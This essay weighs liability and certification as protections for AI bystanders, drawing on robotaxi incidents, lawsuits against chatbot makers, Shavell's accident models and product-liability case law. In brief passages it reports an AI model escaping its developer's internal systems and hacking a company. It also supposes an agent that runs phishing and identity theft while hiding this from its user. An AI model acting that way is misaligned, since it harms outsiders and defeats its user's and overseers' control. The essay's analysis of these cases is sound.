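# Do liability and certification protect people who are not the AI's customers?

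## Who the bystanders are and what the argument claims

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can hurt bystanders as well as the people who use it. A firm that hurts its users tends to lose their business, which gives it a reason to protect them. Bystanders aren't customers, so many writers on AI policy doubt that firms will take enough care to protect them unless something outside the market forces firms to. The two main remedies in the debate are liability and certification. Under liability, an injured bystander sues and the firm pays damages. Under certification, the firm has to show that its system meets a safety standard, and it may lose the right to operate if the system falls short.

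Robotaxis, or driverless cabs, show how users differ from bystanders. *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (Hively, 2026) reports that Waymo, Zoox and Tesla are expanding their services, and that some riders have experienced sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes. A rider who dislikes this can book with a rival next time. Pedestrians have no say in which company's cars they encounter. In August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell while crossing a San Francisco street with her father. He says a Waymo car stopped within 13 feet of her, according to *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026), while Waymo says the car would not have hit her.

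The girl was a bystander. A bystander is anyone a system can harm who is not its customer, whether nearby or far away. Lawyers usually say "third party". A customer is a person or firm that buys, subscribes to or knowingly uses the system. The developer builds the system and the deployer puts it into use. Waymo does both.

Some bystanders are road users who share the street with AI drivers. Some of them have fared worse than the girl in San Francisco, including a child struck by a Waymo near a school in Santa Monica, whom Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* mentions. Other bystanders are people whom a user attacks. James Gates, who survived an alleged poisoning, is suing OpenAI on the claim that its chatbot ChatGPT helped his estranged wife plan his murder, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026). Others are people whom an AI system defames or depicts,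 such as the plaintiff in *St. Clair v. X.AI*, a suit over deepfake images that National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) discusses. Job applicants are bystanders to the screening software that an employer buys. The owners of hacked computers are also bystanders. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan notes that an AI model broke into a company's computers after escaping from its developer's internal systems.

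A customer and a bystander can belong to the same household. If a teenager dies by suicide after a chatbot encouraged it, the teenager was a customer. If a chatbot reinforces a man's delusion that his mother is plotting against him, and he kills her, the mother was a bystander. Plaintiffs have filed lawsuits alleging both kinds of harm.

### The legal and economic terms

Bystanders have no contract with the company, so their claims usually rest on tort law, which lets injured people sue for money over civil wrongs other than breach of contract. In principle, its default rule suits them well. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it.

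Negligence makes people liable only for failing to take reasonable care, and courts tend to read that requirement narrowly. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) gives the example of an SUV driver who runs over a pedestrian. The court will consider whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts in AI cases, similarly, to consider whether the company followed well-established safety practices, but not whether anyone should have built such a system yet.

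Under strict liability, people must pay for harm they cause even if they took reasonable precautions. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a tiger owner whose pet bites off a neighbour's hand and a blaster whose dynamite hits someone with rubble. American courts apply this rule to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, and they are reluctant to add new ones. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues for adding advanced AI.

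Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers legally responsible for harm caused by defective products. It is less strict than its reputation suggests, because it mixes strict rules with rules close to negligence, and the mix varies by state. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School concludes that, for now, negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

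Certification is a finding, by a regulator, a private body or the maker itself, that a system meets a stated standard. A permit is a certificate that a firm must have to operate. Certification and liability differ mainly in timing, as an article in Lawfare explains. Injured people sue after the harm, whereas a public authority sets its safety requirements before the product reaches the market. Lawmakers can also reduce a firm's liability in exchange for certification. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls liability a "stick" and immunity from it a "carrot", which a firm earns by accepting outside audits and disclosing its practices. A safe harbour is one such "carrot", which protects a firm from some liability if the firm meets a stated standard.

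Liability and certification are both meant to correct an external cost, or negative externality, which is a cost that falls on someone other than the people whose decision produces it. The textbook remedy is to make the decision-makers pay. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that a tax does this well for greenhouse gases, because economists can estimate how much danger a ton of carbon dioxide adds, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. With AI the position is roughly reversed. Nobody can measure how much risk one decision in a laboratory adds, but harm should more often be traceable to an identifiable system and the firms behind it. That last claim is a forecast, and it fits a robotaxi collision much better than a job application that software quietly rejected.

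### The case for lawsuits and permits

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has done more than most to focus the argument on bystanders. Customers harmed by an AI system can go to a competitor, demand compensation or stop using such systems. Weil grants that this pressure is imperfect, since some harms are hard to notice and switching can be costly, but third parties have "no market leverage" at all. Developers, deployers and users collect the revenue and savings while some of the harm falls on people outside the arrangement, so too little is predictably spent on those people's safety. Weil goes further in *The limits of liability* (2024), arguing that most of the risk from advanced AI falls on people who had no choice about it.

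Liability makes a firm pay for the injuries it causes, which gives it a reason to prevent them. The firm can choose the cheapest effective way to do so, such as a different design, more testing or a later release. Weil prefers this to detailed regulation largely because experts disagree sharply about how dangerous AI is. A legislature has to settle that disagreement before it writes safety rules, while a court can start from an injury that has already happened. The firm also knows its own system better than any official does, but regulation gives it little reason to do more than the rules require. The pressure on the firm also eases once a regulator has approved a product, whereas the threat of a lawsuit lasts as long as the product is in use.

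Weil wants strict liability to protect bystanders. In one example, a user tells an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest route is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides what it is doing, so even a careful user would not prevent or discover it. Under current Rhode Island law, Weil says, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer neglected and that would have stopped the theft, and there may be none that they can prove. Under SB 358, a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design, the developer would have to pay if the victims showed instead that the conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any firm that modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it.

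Other lawyers who favour liability expect less of it. Van der Merwe and his co-authors see it as a supplement to regulation, and would choose regulation if they could have only one. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability, partly for the sake of outsiders, because AI models also benefit people who never pay for them, and a developer that must pay for every harm but cannot charge for every benefit may hold back useful tools. Weil replies that subsidies are a better way to reward such benefits than excusing firms from paying for the harm they cause. Weil also concedes that lawsuits will do little about election misinformation, harms with very long causal chains, governments, foreign developers with no local assets, or disasters too large for any firm to pay for, although punitive damages in smaller cases might help with some of these disasters.

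The argument for permits relies on the threat of exclusion. Its best-known statement is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They point out that competition drove safety down in garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation because companies could push the cost of accidents onto others, until regulation made the companies bear it. They interpret the driverless-car industry the same way. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, leads the field; Cruise, which was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind; and Uber, which had a lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe that safety helped cause these outcomes, and that an "ever-present threat of license revocation" restrained companies.

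A handful of firms is weak evidence for a causal claim, and people who follow the industry explain the end of Cruise differently. Changing Lanes attributes it to the company's lack of candour with the California regulator after a Cruise car injured a pedestrian, by which time General Motors, its parent, had lost more than $10 billion on it. In either account, falling out with the regulator was expensive. A voluntary seal constrains a company less than a permit does. Companies benefit from a seal if it wins sales, since buyers find it hard to judge safety themselves, but the buyers who look for one are mostly thinking of their own safety.

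### Ball's doubt

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, thinks this debate has its priorities wrong. In the newsletter's comments, Ball complained that safety advocates "myopically obsess about third party harm" and asked why injuries to "truly uninvolved bystanders" should be such an urgent problem. Ball does not deny that these injuries happen, and the essay under discussion, *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, gives examples, such as an AI sales agent that defames another business while courting a customer. But Ball suspects that the cases contracts cannot handle are fairly rare, and thinks the attention they get distracts from the risks that ordinary businesses and their insurers face now.

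Ball proposes that AI systems negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an AI agent. The contract would divide the risk between the parties and, where bystanders might be harmed, include terms to compensate them. Companies that took part would be shielded from tort claims. A commenter, called Cullen by other readers, objected that a bystander signs no contract. Somebody has to bear the loss, and leaving it with the victim is as much a policy choice as moving it to a careless developer, who could have prevented the harm far more easily. The objection is a good one, because two parties bargaining over their own risks have little reason to provide compensation for a stranger unless the law requires it or the stranger could otherwise sue, and Ball's shield would block such suits.

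Ball has a stronger case for doubting that liability changes what firms do. Ball cites empirical research that casts doubt on whether tort liability makes companies take precautions, and argues that managers tend to avoid thinking about extreme risks. Cullen answered only that price signals, including liability, are still one of the better tools societies have found. Ball also distrusts judges and juries on technical questions. Fathom's *Do AI Developers Have a Duty to Keep* raises the same concern, since a juror may have to decide whether a company chose its safety tests reasonably ten years earlier, in a field that has since changed.

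### What has to hold

Whether lawsuits protect a bystander depends on a chain of conditions, and a break anywhere weakens the whole.

1. The victim knows of the harm, and knows that an AI system had a part in it. A woman whose bank password a thief steals with AI's help may never find out about the AI, as van der Merwe and colleagues note. A rejected applicant may see only the rejection.
2. The victim has a legal claim. Negligence law covers purely financial or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances, and firms dispute that they answer for their users' crimes. A woman injured in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, reports DeBois (2026), in *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime*. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over that shooting, saying that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according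 to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.
3. The victim can prove it. That means connecting what the developer did to how the model behaved, and the model's behaviour to the injury, often with several firms in between. The expense and uncertainty lower what a victim can get in a settlement, and put some off suing at all.
4. There is a defendant who can pay. A thief or a gunman often cannot, and a large enough disaster would exceed the assets of any developer.
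5. The expected payment changes the firm's choices. Managers have to judge their own risks soberly, and the firms keenest to release a model may be the ones that most overrate its safety. Some may respond by investigating less, since a record of known dangers would help a plaintiff show negligence.

If each of the first four conditions held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, the firm would pay in only about 41% of cases. But the threat of liability can work even if few claims reach a verdict, because most viable claims settle and the prospect of years in court can itself make a company careful.

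Certification has to meet fewer conditions than liability to protect bystanders. The test must measure harm to them, and failing it must have consequences for the firm. An employer could have its hiring software certified for how well the people it recommends perform, and learn nothing about the good candidates it wrongly rejects. Even a test that counted those candidates would achieve little if the vendor could fail it and keep selling. Certification matters more when it also protects the developer from lawsuits. California's SB 813, a proposal described in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, would have shielded developers from liability claims if they complied with third-party standards, including standards not found in any law. If such a standard left out harm to bystanders, they could lose the ability to sue as well.

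## Why firms have less reason to protect strangers than customers

Economists have a simple model of why a firm may protect its customers and neglect everyone else. Steven Shavell, who did much to develop it, gives an example in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) in which an accident costs its victim 100. The party that creates the risk can take no care, moderate care or high care. More care costs more money but makes the accident less likely.

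| Care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Cost of care | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Moderate | 10% | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| High | 8% | 8 | 6 | 14 |

The total cost is the cost of care plus the expected harm, which is the chance of an accident multiplied by 100. Spending 3 on care reduces expected harm by 5, but spending another 3 reduces it by only 2. Moderate care is therefore the best choice because it has the lowest total cost, even though it leaves a 10% risk of an accident. Shavell accepts that many people think fairness requires a wrongdoer to compensate the victim, but leaves this out of the calculation to keep the analysis simple.

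### What customers do that strangers cannot

Suppose that nobody can sue the firm, that each unit of its product costs 10 to make before any spending on safety, and that competition keeps the price equal to the cost. Customers who know the risk will add the harm they expect to suffer to the price they pay. A careless firm charges 10, but the total cost to the customer is 25. A moderately careful firm charges 13, for a total cost of 23, and a highly careful one charges 16, for a total cost of 24. Well-informed customers therefore prefer the moderately careful firm, and they get the best level of care without going to court. Shavell makes the same point with slightly different numbers.

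If the accident instead happens to a stranger (Shavell's word for a bystander), customers compare only the prices of 10, 13 and 16 and buy from the careless firm. A firm that spends 3 on protecting strangers loses sales to one that doesn't, so no firm takes care, and strangers bear an expected harm of 15. Competition therefore makes firms more dangerous for strangers, even though it makes them safer for customers. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same pattern in the early steamboat and meatpacking industries.

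Customers get this protection only if they can tell a careful firm from a careless one. If they can't, a firm gains nothing by being careful, and it neglects its customers too. Shavell expects people to know the risks of hammers and bicycles fairly well, and those of drugs, cars and machines less well. Businesses that buy often and in bulk tend to know more than households. Many buyers of AI systems probably know too little to reward a careful developer, so the market may protect them poorly too. Better information would help these customers but not strangers.

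Strangers benefit from some precautions that firms take for their customers. Brakes that stop a robotaxi from hitting a lorry also stop it from hitting a cyclist. But other precautions help one group and bother the other. A car that brakes hard whenever it sees a shape it can't identify is safer for pedestrians, but riders already complain about sudden stops. Firms that make hiring software have even less reason to protect applicants, because their customer, the employer, may never notice the good applicants it lost.

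### How large the threat has to be

Liability puts a price on harm to strangers. The size of that price depends on the firm's effective liability, which is what it expects to pay per accident: the chance that it pays at all, times the smaller of the harm and its assets. Call this amount L. Under strict liability the firm's expected costs are:

- 0.15 × L with no care;
- 3 + 0.10 × L with moderate care;
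- 6 + 0.08 × L with high care.

Moderate care is cheaper than no care only if 0.05 × L is more than 3, so L must exceed 60. If victims always recover the full 100, the firm takes moderate care, as it should. High care is cheapest only if L exceeds 150, which would require punitive damages.

If the firm's effective liability, L, is 50, it expects to pay 7.5 with no care and 8 with moderate care, so it takes no care and treats the damages as a cost of doing business. In the earlier calculation, the firm paid in about 41% of cases, so L is at most 41, which is also too low to make the firm take care in this example. L is lower when victims can't prove their claims or the firm has few assets.

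Real firms choose among many precautions, and each has its own threshold, which is its cost divided by the reduction in the chance of an accident. A precaution that costs 1 and cuts the chance by five percentage points has a threshold of 20. Society gains from every precaution with a threshold below 100, but the firm adopts only those with a threshold below L. When L is low, the firm still adopts the cheap and effective precautions, but strangers go without more expensive ones that would also have been worth the money.

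Under negligence, if courts require moderate care, a firm that takes it avoids the whole bill, whereas under strict liability it would save only a third of it. The firm therefore compares the cost of that care, 3, with 0.15 × L, and the threshold for L falls to 20. In theory, negligence gives the firm a stronger reason to take moderate care. But a victim must also show what the firm did wrong, which makes payment less likely and so lowers L. The victims of Weil's identity-stealing agent, for example, might get nothing.

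Courts also see only some of what a firm does. Shavell points out that a court can establish how fast a driver was going, but not how often the driver usually looks in the mirror. A driver who fears only a finding of negligence has a reason to watch the speed and neglect the mirror. Likewise, a court can find out whether an AI developer ran a well-known safety test, but it will struggle to find out how hard the developer's staff looked for problems the test misses. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to do both.

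Some victims can protect themselves. In another of Shavell's examples, the injurer spends 3 on care, the victim spends 2, and the chance of an accident falls to 6%, for a total cost of 11 including expected accident losses. Victims who expect full compensation have no reason to spend the 2, so the law usually denies or reduces damages for careless victims. This rule matters for pedestrians, who can look before they cross, although the fear of injury already gives them a good reason to. It matters less when an AI system defames a business, because the business could have done little to prevent it.

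### Careful firms can still do too much

Care is how safely a firm does something, and activity is how much of it the firm does. Shavell extends the example by letting the injurer repeat the risky activity. The first round brings a benefit of 40, the second 20, the third 9 and the fourth 2, and a fifth would bring a loss. With moderate care, each round costs 3 in care and 10 in expected harm. A round is worthwhile only if it brings more than 13, so the injurer should stop after two.

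Under a negligence rule, an injurer who takes moderate care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. The injurer therefore goes ahead with the third round, which brings a benefit of 9 for a cost of 3, even though it also adds 10 of expected harm to other people. An injurer who faces no liability takes no care and continues to the fourth round.

| Rule, if victims always recover in full | Care | Rounds | Expected harm to strangers | Benefit minus all costs |
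|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | None | 4 | 60 | 11 |
| Negligence | Moderate | 3 | 30 | 30 |
| Strict liability | Moderate | 2 | 20 | 34 |

For a firm, the adjustment comes through the price. If petrol companies are strictly liable when their tankers explode, the price of petrol includes the expected harm to people near the road, and drivers buy less of it. Under negligence, a careful company isn't liable for that harm, so its price leaves it out. Weil's SUV driver benefits from the same gap in negligence law. Courts could in theory find a firm negligent for producing too much, but they would have to decide how much the product is worth to its buyers, which Shavell compares to planning an economy.

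An AI company's activity level might be the number of cars in its fleet or the number of copies of an agent it runs. If it doubles its fleet, it should expect about twice as many of the collisions that careful engineering doesn't prevent. How much this matters depends on how much danger remains after reasonable care, which is very little for mowing a lawn and a lot for blasting rock. Experts on advanced AI disagree about whether it is more like mowing or blasting, and this explains much of the disagreement between supporters of strict liability and supporters of negligence.

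Strict liability also loses its advantage if the threat is too weak. When L is 50, a strictly liable injurer takes no care and completes three rounds, for an expected harm of 45. Under negligence with the same L, the injurer takes moderate care and completes three rounds, for an expected harm of 30. This comparison overstates the advantage of negligence, though, because a victim who has to prove carelessness will win less often.

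### The case that lawsuits add little

Ball's doubt about whether liability changes what firms do has serious academic support. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that the benefits of product liability are probably smaller than its costs for many widely sold products. They use "product liability" to mean only a manufacturer's liability to its own customers.

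Polinsky and Shavell's main point is that liability should be credited only with the safety it adds to what markets and regulators already achieve. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90% after an E. coli outbreak, and Audi's car sales fell by 69% after reports of sudden acceleration. Regulators also watch cars, drugs and aircraft closely. Polinsky and Shavell expect these pressures to be strongest for widely sold products, because faults in them interest both journalists and officials. Meanwhile, surveys suggest that the American tort system spends about a dollar on legal and administrative costs for every dollar that reaches a victim.

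The studies they cite mostly look at the 1970s and 1980s, when product lawsuits multiplied in the United States. George Priest found no visible effect on national accident rates. Those rates included many accidents that had nothing to do with faulty products, however, so a small improvement would not have shown up. Studies of single industries reached similar results:

- **Small aircraft.** Manufacturers' spending on liability claims rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. Andrew Craig and Robert Martin found that the rate of fatal accidents kept falling, but more slowly than before. A 2008 study by Randy Nelson and James Drews found that strict liability made matters worse, because fewer people bought new planes and more flew old ones.
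- **Cars.** John Graham examined deaths from 1950 to 1988 and found no statistically significant effect. Graham also studied five safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, and concluded that liability was never necessary for the improvement, although it sometimes hastened it.
- **Vaccines.** Makers of the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus faced an average of two lawsuits a year in 1978–1980 and 217 a year in 1985–1987. Richard Manning found that the vaccine did not become any safer. Its price rose twentyfold, and over a million fewer preschool children received it.

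The law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review* with *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010). They object that these studies examine the wrong change. Injured customers could already sue for negligence before the 1960s, and the later change was a stricter rule for defective products. Studying that change can't show how safe products would be if customers could not sue at all.

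Goldberg and Zipursky think their opponents overrate markets and regulators. Buyers may learn of a danger only after years of injuries, as happened with defective Firestone tyres, which probably killed several hundred people before the recall. Lawsuits also uncover facts that journalists and regulators then use, so markets and regulators might work less well without them. Goldberg and Zipursky cite interviews in which executives of large firms ranked liability above regulation and reputation as an influence on design, though the same executives often found the signal from liability unclear. They also consider planes and vaccines unusual products, because a plane needs much the same technology to fly as to avoid crashing, and biology and regulation leave a vaccine maker few alternative designs.

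Polinsky and Shavell (2010) reply in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* that their critics misrepresent their position. They say they proposed judging product liability product by product, not abolishing it for all widely sold goods. They add that Goldberg and Zipursky ignore the cost of litigation and cite no study in which product liability reduced accidents. The interviews do not provide that evidence, since executives' accounts of design decisions do not measure injuries.

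Both sides have a point, and Shavell's model shows why the studies are so inconclusive. Strict liability and negligence produce the same care when both work well, so a move from one to the other should barely change how safely firms behave. A firm whose effective liability was already above 60 also wouldn't take more care until it passed 150. Flat accident rates could therefore mean either that liability has no effect or that firms already faced enough of it to take care. This explanation fits the vaccine study less well, because the makers faced hardly any lawsuits at the start. A better one may be that they had no safer vaccine available.

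The model predicts less activity under strict liability. Sales of small planes fell from 17,811 in 1978 to 1,143 a decade later, and manufacturers blamed the cost of liability. Polinsky and Shavell consider the fall a loss, because pilots already knew the risks and had decided flying was worth it.

In *The Law and Economics of Products Liability* (2013), Keith Hylton, a law professor at Boston University, argues that markets deal well with obvious dangers but badly with products whose benefits are visible and whose risks are hidden. Many AI systems fit that description. Hylton thinks product liability probably does more good than harm, despite its expense, but says that reliably judging the whole system requires empirical work.

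### What the sceptics concede about strangers

Much of Polinsky and Shavell's case against liability does not apply to strangers, whom they treat separately. They conclude that market forces will not make firms safer for strangers. A pizza parlour loses business if its pizzas poison customers, they write, but probably not if its delivery vans hit pedestrians. They also note that Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion in the quarter after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. A single quarter's revenue is weak evidence because it depends on the price of oil, but the argument holds without it.

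Polinsky and Shavell make a similar concession about prices. Customers who know that a pizza may poison them will be put off without a higher price, but they will ignore a danger to pedestrians unless it raises the price they pay. For both reasons, Polinsky and Shavell say that the rationale for liability is stronger when the victims are strangers.

They make this comparison without saying that lawsuits by strangers are worth what they cost. A footnote adds that the rest of their analysis still applies: regulation helps, the case for compensation is weak, and litigation is expensive. But the concession weakens their broader scepticism because, as Goldberg and Zipursky observe, exempting lawsuits by bystanders from it makes sense only if liability influences firms.

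Legal costs could still change which rule is best for strangers. In one calculation, Polinsky and Shavell assume that each side spends a third of the harm on litigation, or about 67 in total for an accident that causes 100 in harm. With that assumption, the net benefit of strict liability in the table of activity levels falls from 34 to about 21. That is still more than the 11 without liability, but less than the 30 under negligence if nobody sues a careful firm. The numbers are invented, and the order could easily be different in a real industry.

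There is much less evidence than theory about strangers. Polinsky and Shavell give no separate figures for pedestrians or for people on the ground when a plane crashes, so their studies do not show whether liability protects outsiders. The vaccine study comes closest, and its result is discouraging. Lawsuits by vaccinated people's families drove up the vaccine's price, and the children who then missed it could infect others with whooping cough or diphtheria. However, those lawsuits concerned harm to users, and a rule that made firms pay for harm to strangers might work differently.

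Research on driving is more relevant, because drivers often injure people they have no dealings with. Shavell reviewed the empirical work on liability and accidents in 2002 and called it somewhat limited. The individual studies he listed were all about cars, and they are an imperfect guide to AI companies. Drivers may get hurt in the crashes they cause, which gives them a reason to be careful that a software developer does not have.

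## When an injured bystander has a legal claim

A driver who hits a pedestrian owes damages even though the pedestrian never bought anything from the driver. Manufacturers long escaped that rule because, as Cochran (1993) explains in *Dangerous Products and Injured Bystanders*, courts at first let people sue a careless manufacturer only if they had a contract with it, a requirement lawyers call privity. The classic case, *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), concerned someone who used the product, but its rule also excluded bystanders. New York's highest court abandoned the requirement in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* in 1916, and the rest of the United States followed. Since then, bystanders have been able to sue manufacturers for negligence.

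Courts took longer to extend strict liability for defective products to bystanders. The rule grew out of the law of warranty, under which a seller promises the buyer, but not strangers, that the goods are sound. In 1960 the Supreme Court of New Jersey extended a car's warranty to the buyer's wife. A few years later the American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of American law, recognised strict liability for defective products. It noted that courts had so far applied the rule only to users and consumers, and it took no position on whether the rule should cover anyone else.

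In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a Rambler had veered into oncoming traffic and killed the driver of another car. The Supreme Court of California allowed the driver's family to claim against the Rambler's manufacturer without proving negligence, because buyers can inspect a car and choose a reputable maker and dealer, while bystanders can do neither. In a passage that Cochran quotes, the judges wrote that "the bystander is in greater need of protection from defective products", and that any difference in how the law treats the two groups should favour bystanders. Most American courts let bystanders sue on the same terms as customers, but not on better ones.

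### How close a bystander has to be

The victim in *Elmore* was on the same road as the defective car, but an AI system can injure someone in another country. It therefore matters whether the law protects only people near the product.

Jo Ann Allen's husband installed insulation containing asbestos on two General Electric turbines at a Maryland power plant in 1963 and 1964. She never visited the plant, but the insulators had no place to shower or change, so he came home in his work clothes, and she shook them out and washed them every other day. She later developed mesothelioma, a cancer associated with asbestos, and died. A trial court in Washington, D.C., rejected her claims for negligence, failure to warn and defective design. Her side appealed only on the design claim, and the trial court then rejected it again because it thought Maryland law didn't allow bystanders to bring such a claim.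 The appeal court asked Maryland's judges whether a bystander has to prove that the manufacturer owed her a duty, in addition to what a customer has to prove.

In *Quinn v. GE* (2026), the Supreme Court of Maryland answered that someone in Allen's position does not. Her estate has to prove the same four things as a customer:

1. The product was defective when it left the seller's control.
2. It was unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer.
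3. The defect caused the injury.
4. The product reached the consumer without substantial change.

The judges reasoned that proof of a defect already implies enough fault to justify liability, and that the cost of an injury should fall on those best able to bear it.

General Electric proposed to define a bystander as "someone present when and where the products at issue were used". A pedestrian would meet that definition, but a company that an AI agent hacks from another continent might not. The judges declined to adopt the definition and offered none of their own. They also rewrote the question so that their answer covers only a household member exposed to asbestos dust from a user's work clothes. A court could extend their reasoning to distant victims of AI, but the ruling does not require it to.

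The four elements would also be hard to establish in an AI case. American courts have not settled whether software is a product, although the European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats it as one. If a business retrains a model on its own data before using it, the developer could argue that the model changed substantially after leaving the developer's control.

### What a customer can sign away

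Customers can, within limits, give up their own rights against a seller, but not a stranger's. A contract binds the people who agree to it, and a bystander's tort claim doesn't depend on the contract. On fairness, Cochran adds that bystanders have had no chance to bargain for more safety, and that they generally get neither the use of the product nor a share of the savings when its maker chooses a cheaper, more dangerous design. A customer, by contrast, may accept the risk in return for a lower price.

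A contract can still determine who finally pays. A developer may require a business customer to reimburse it for any damages it pays to outsiders, an arrangement known as an indemnity. The victim can still sue the developer, but the developer has less reason to worry about the result if a solvent customer will repay it. The customer gains a reason to look for a safer system.

Two lawsuits show how a bystander's claim differs from a customer's. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. According to Fortune (2025), her heirs are suing OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. A separate federal suit concerns his suicide. Daily Journal (2026) reports that the plaintiffs in both cases rely on strict liability as well as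 negligence. Any terms that Soelberg accepted as a user could complicate the suit over his own death, but they cannot bind his mother, who had not agreed to them.

### When buyers prefer the more dangerous design

Bystanders gain less than it seems from suing on the same terms as customers, because courts developed those terms with customers in mind. Under the consumer-expectations test, which the American Law Institute adopted in the 1960s, a design is defective only if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test makes some sense when a buyer sues, since buyers can weigh a known danger against the price, but much less when anyone else does. If every driver knows that heavy cars are worse for pedestrians, a heavy car is no more dangerous than drivers expect, so a pedestrian who relies on the test will lose.

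Cochran finds the same way of thinking in two other rules. In many states, a product isn't defective if the danger is one of its inherent characteristics, however great the risk. In some states, a manufacturer isn't liable for a danger that is obvious to the consumer. An AI developer might invoke both rules by arguing that a chatbot that writes persuasively will inevitably write persuasive fraud, and that this danger is obvious to everyone who uses one.

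The consumer-expectations test often does bystanders no harm, because they and the customers want the same thing. Drivers expect their brakes to work, for example, so a cyclist injured by a brake failure can rely on that expectation. The test becomes a problem for bystanders when customers can make themselves safer or more comfortable by shifting risk onto them.

The robotaxi that brakes for shapes it can't identify is an example. Suppose that the company can choose between that cautious setting and a smooth one, on which the car brakes only when the software is fairly sure that somebody is in the road, with these results:

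| Setting | Harm to riders | Harm to pedestrians | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Cautious | 4 | 5 | 9 |

Riders prefer the smooth setting and get the ride they expect, so an injured pedestrian would have no case under the consumer-expectations test, even though the company chose the setting that does more harm.

Leaving conflicts like this to negligence law is a more convincing answer in the legal literature than abandoning strict product liability altogether, as some critics would. Courts added strict product liability to negligence law to protect disappointed customers, and everyone else can still sue for negligence. In a negligence case, harm to pedestrians counts as much as harm to riders. The company could have reduced the harm to pedestrians by 7 while leaving its riders 3 worse off, so a court could call its choice careless.

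Some states also let a plaintiff win by showing that a design's risks outweigh its benefits, whatever consumers expected. California has allowed this since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* in 1978, and it requires the manufacturer to show that a safer design would have been too burdensome. This burden on the manufacturer helps the pedestrian more than ordinary negligence would, because the company knows much more about alternative designs.

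Cochran would consider going further and making the manufacturers of some dangerous products pay injured bystanders even when the product has no defect, much as people who use explosives are strictly liable for the harm they cause. Cochran thinks the argument is strongest for products that a large part of the population doesn't use, because their users expose other people to a risk that those people don't impose in return. The robotaxi company would then also pay for the 5 of harm that remains on the cautious setting. James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, two leading scholars of product liability, argued that courts would not and should not make manufacturers pay where there is no defect. Cochran replies that their objections are much weaker when the victim is a bystander. For chatbots, the argument from one-sided risk becomes somewhat weaker as more of the population uses them.

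Chatbots are also a harder case for negligence than robotaxis are. Users want their conversations to stay private, and a company that reported them to the police too readily would lose customers. People threatened by a violent user would want the company to report more. When the company stays silent, it does what its ordinary customers expect, so the consumer-expectations test does not help the victims of a shooting. In a negligence case, a court can weigh the privacy of many users against the safety of a few strangers. But the victims must then prove that the company owed them a duty, which Allen's estate did not have to do. American courts have been especially reluctant to find a duty to protect one person from another's crime.

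### When somebody else commits the crime

In negligence law, a company owes care to the people it could foresee endangering, and it is liable only for the kinds of harm it could foresee. Someone else's deliberate crime makes both the duty and the liability harder to establish. Courts have often treated such a crime as a new cause that displaces the company's earlier carelessness, so that only the criminal is liable. They are more willing to hold the careless party responsible when its conduct was careless because the crime was likely. For example, if a man has just threatened his neighbour and a friend hands him a loaded gun, the friend can be liable for negligent entrustment even though the man fired the shot. A customer's carelessness is less of an obstacle to a claim against the company. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the jury held Tesla partly responsible for a bystander's death even though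 the driver had been inattentive.

A woman suing OpenAI anonymously has applied the idea of negligent entrustment to a chatbot. Her ex-boyfriend allegedly used ChatGPT to write false, clinical-sounding reports that described her as dangerous and abusive, and sent them to her family, friends, colleagues and clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). Her lawyers, quoted in the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), argue that OpenAI owed care to "foreseeable victims" when it decided whether to keep giving access to a user it knew, or should have known, was dangerous.

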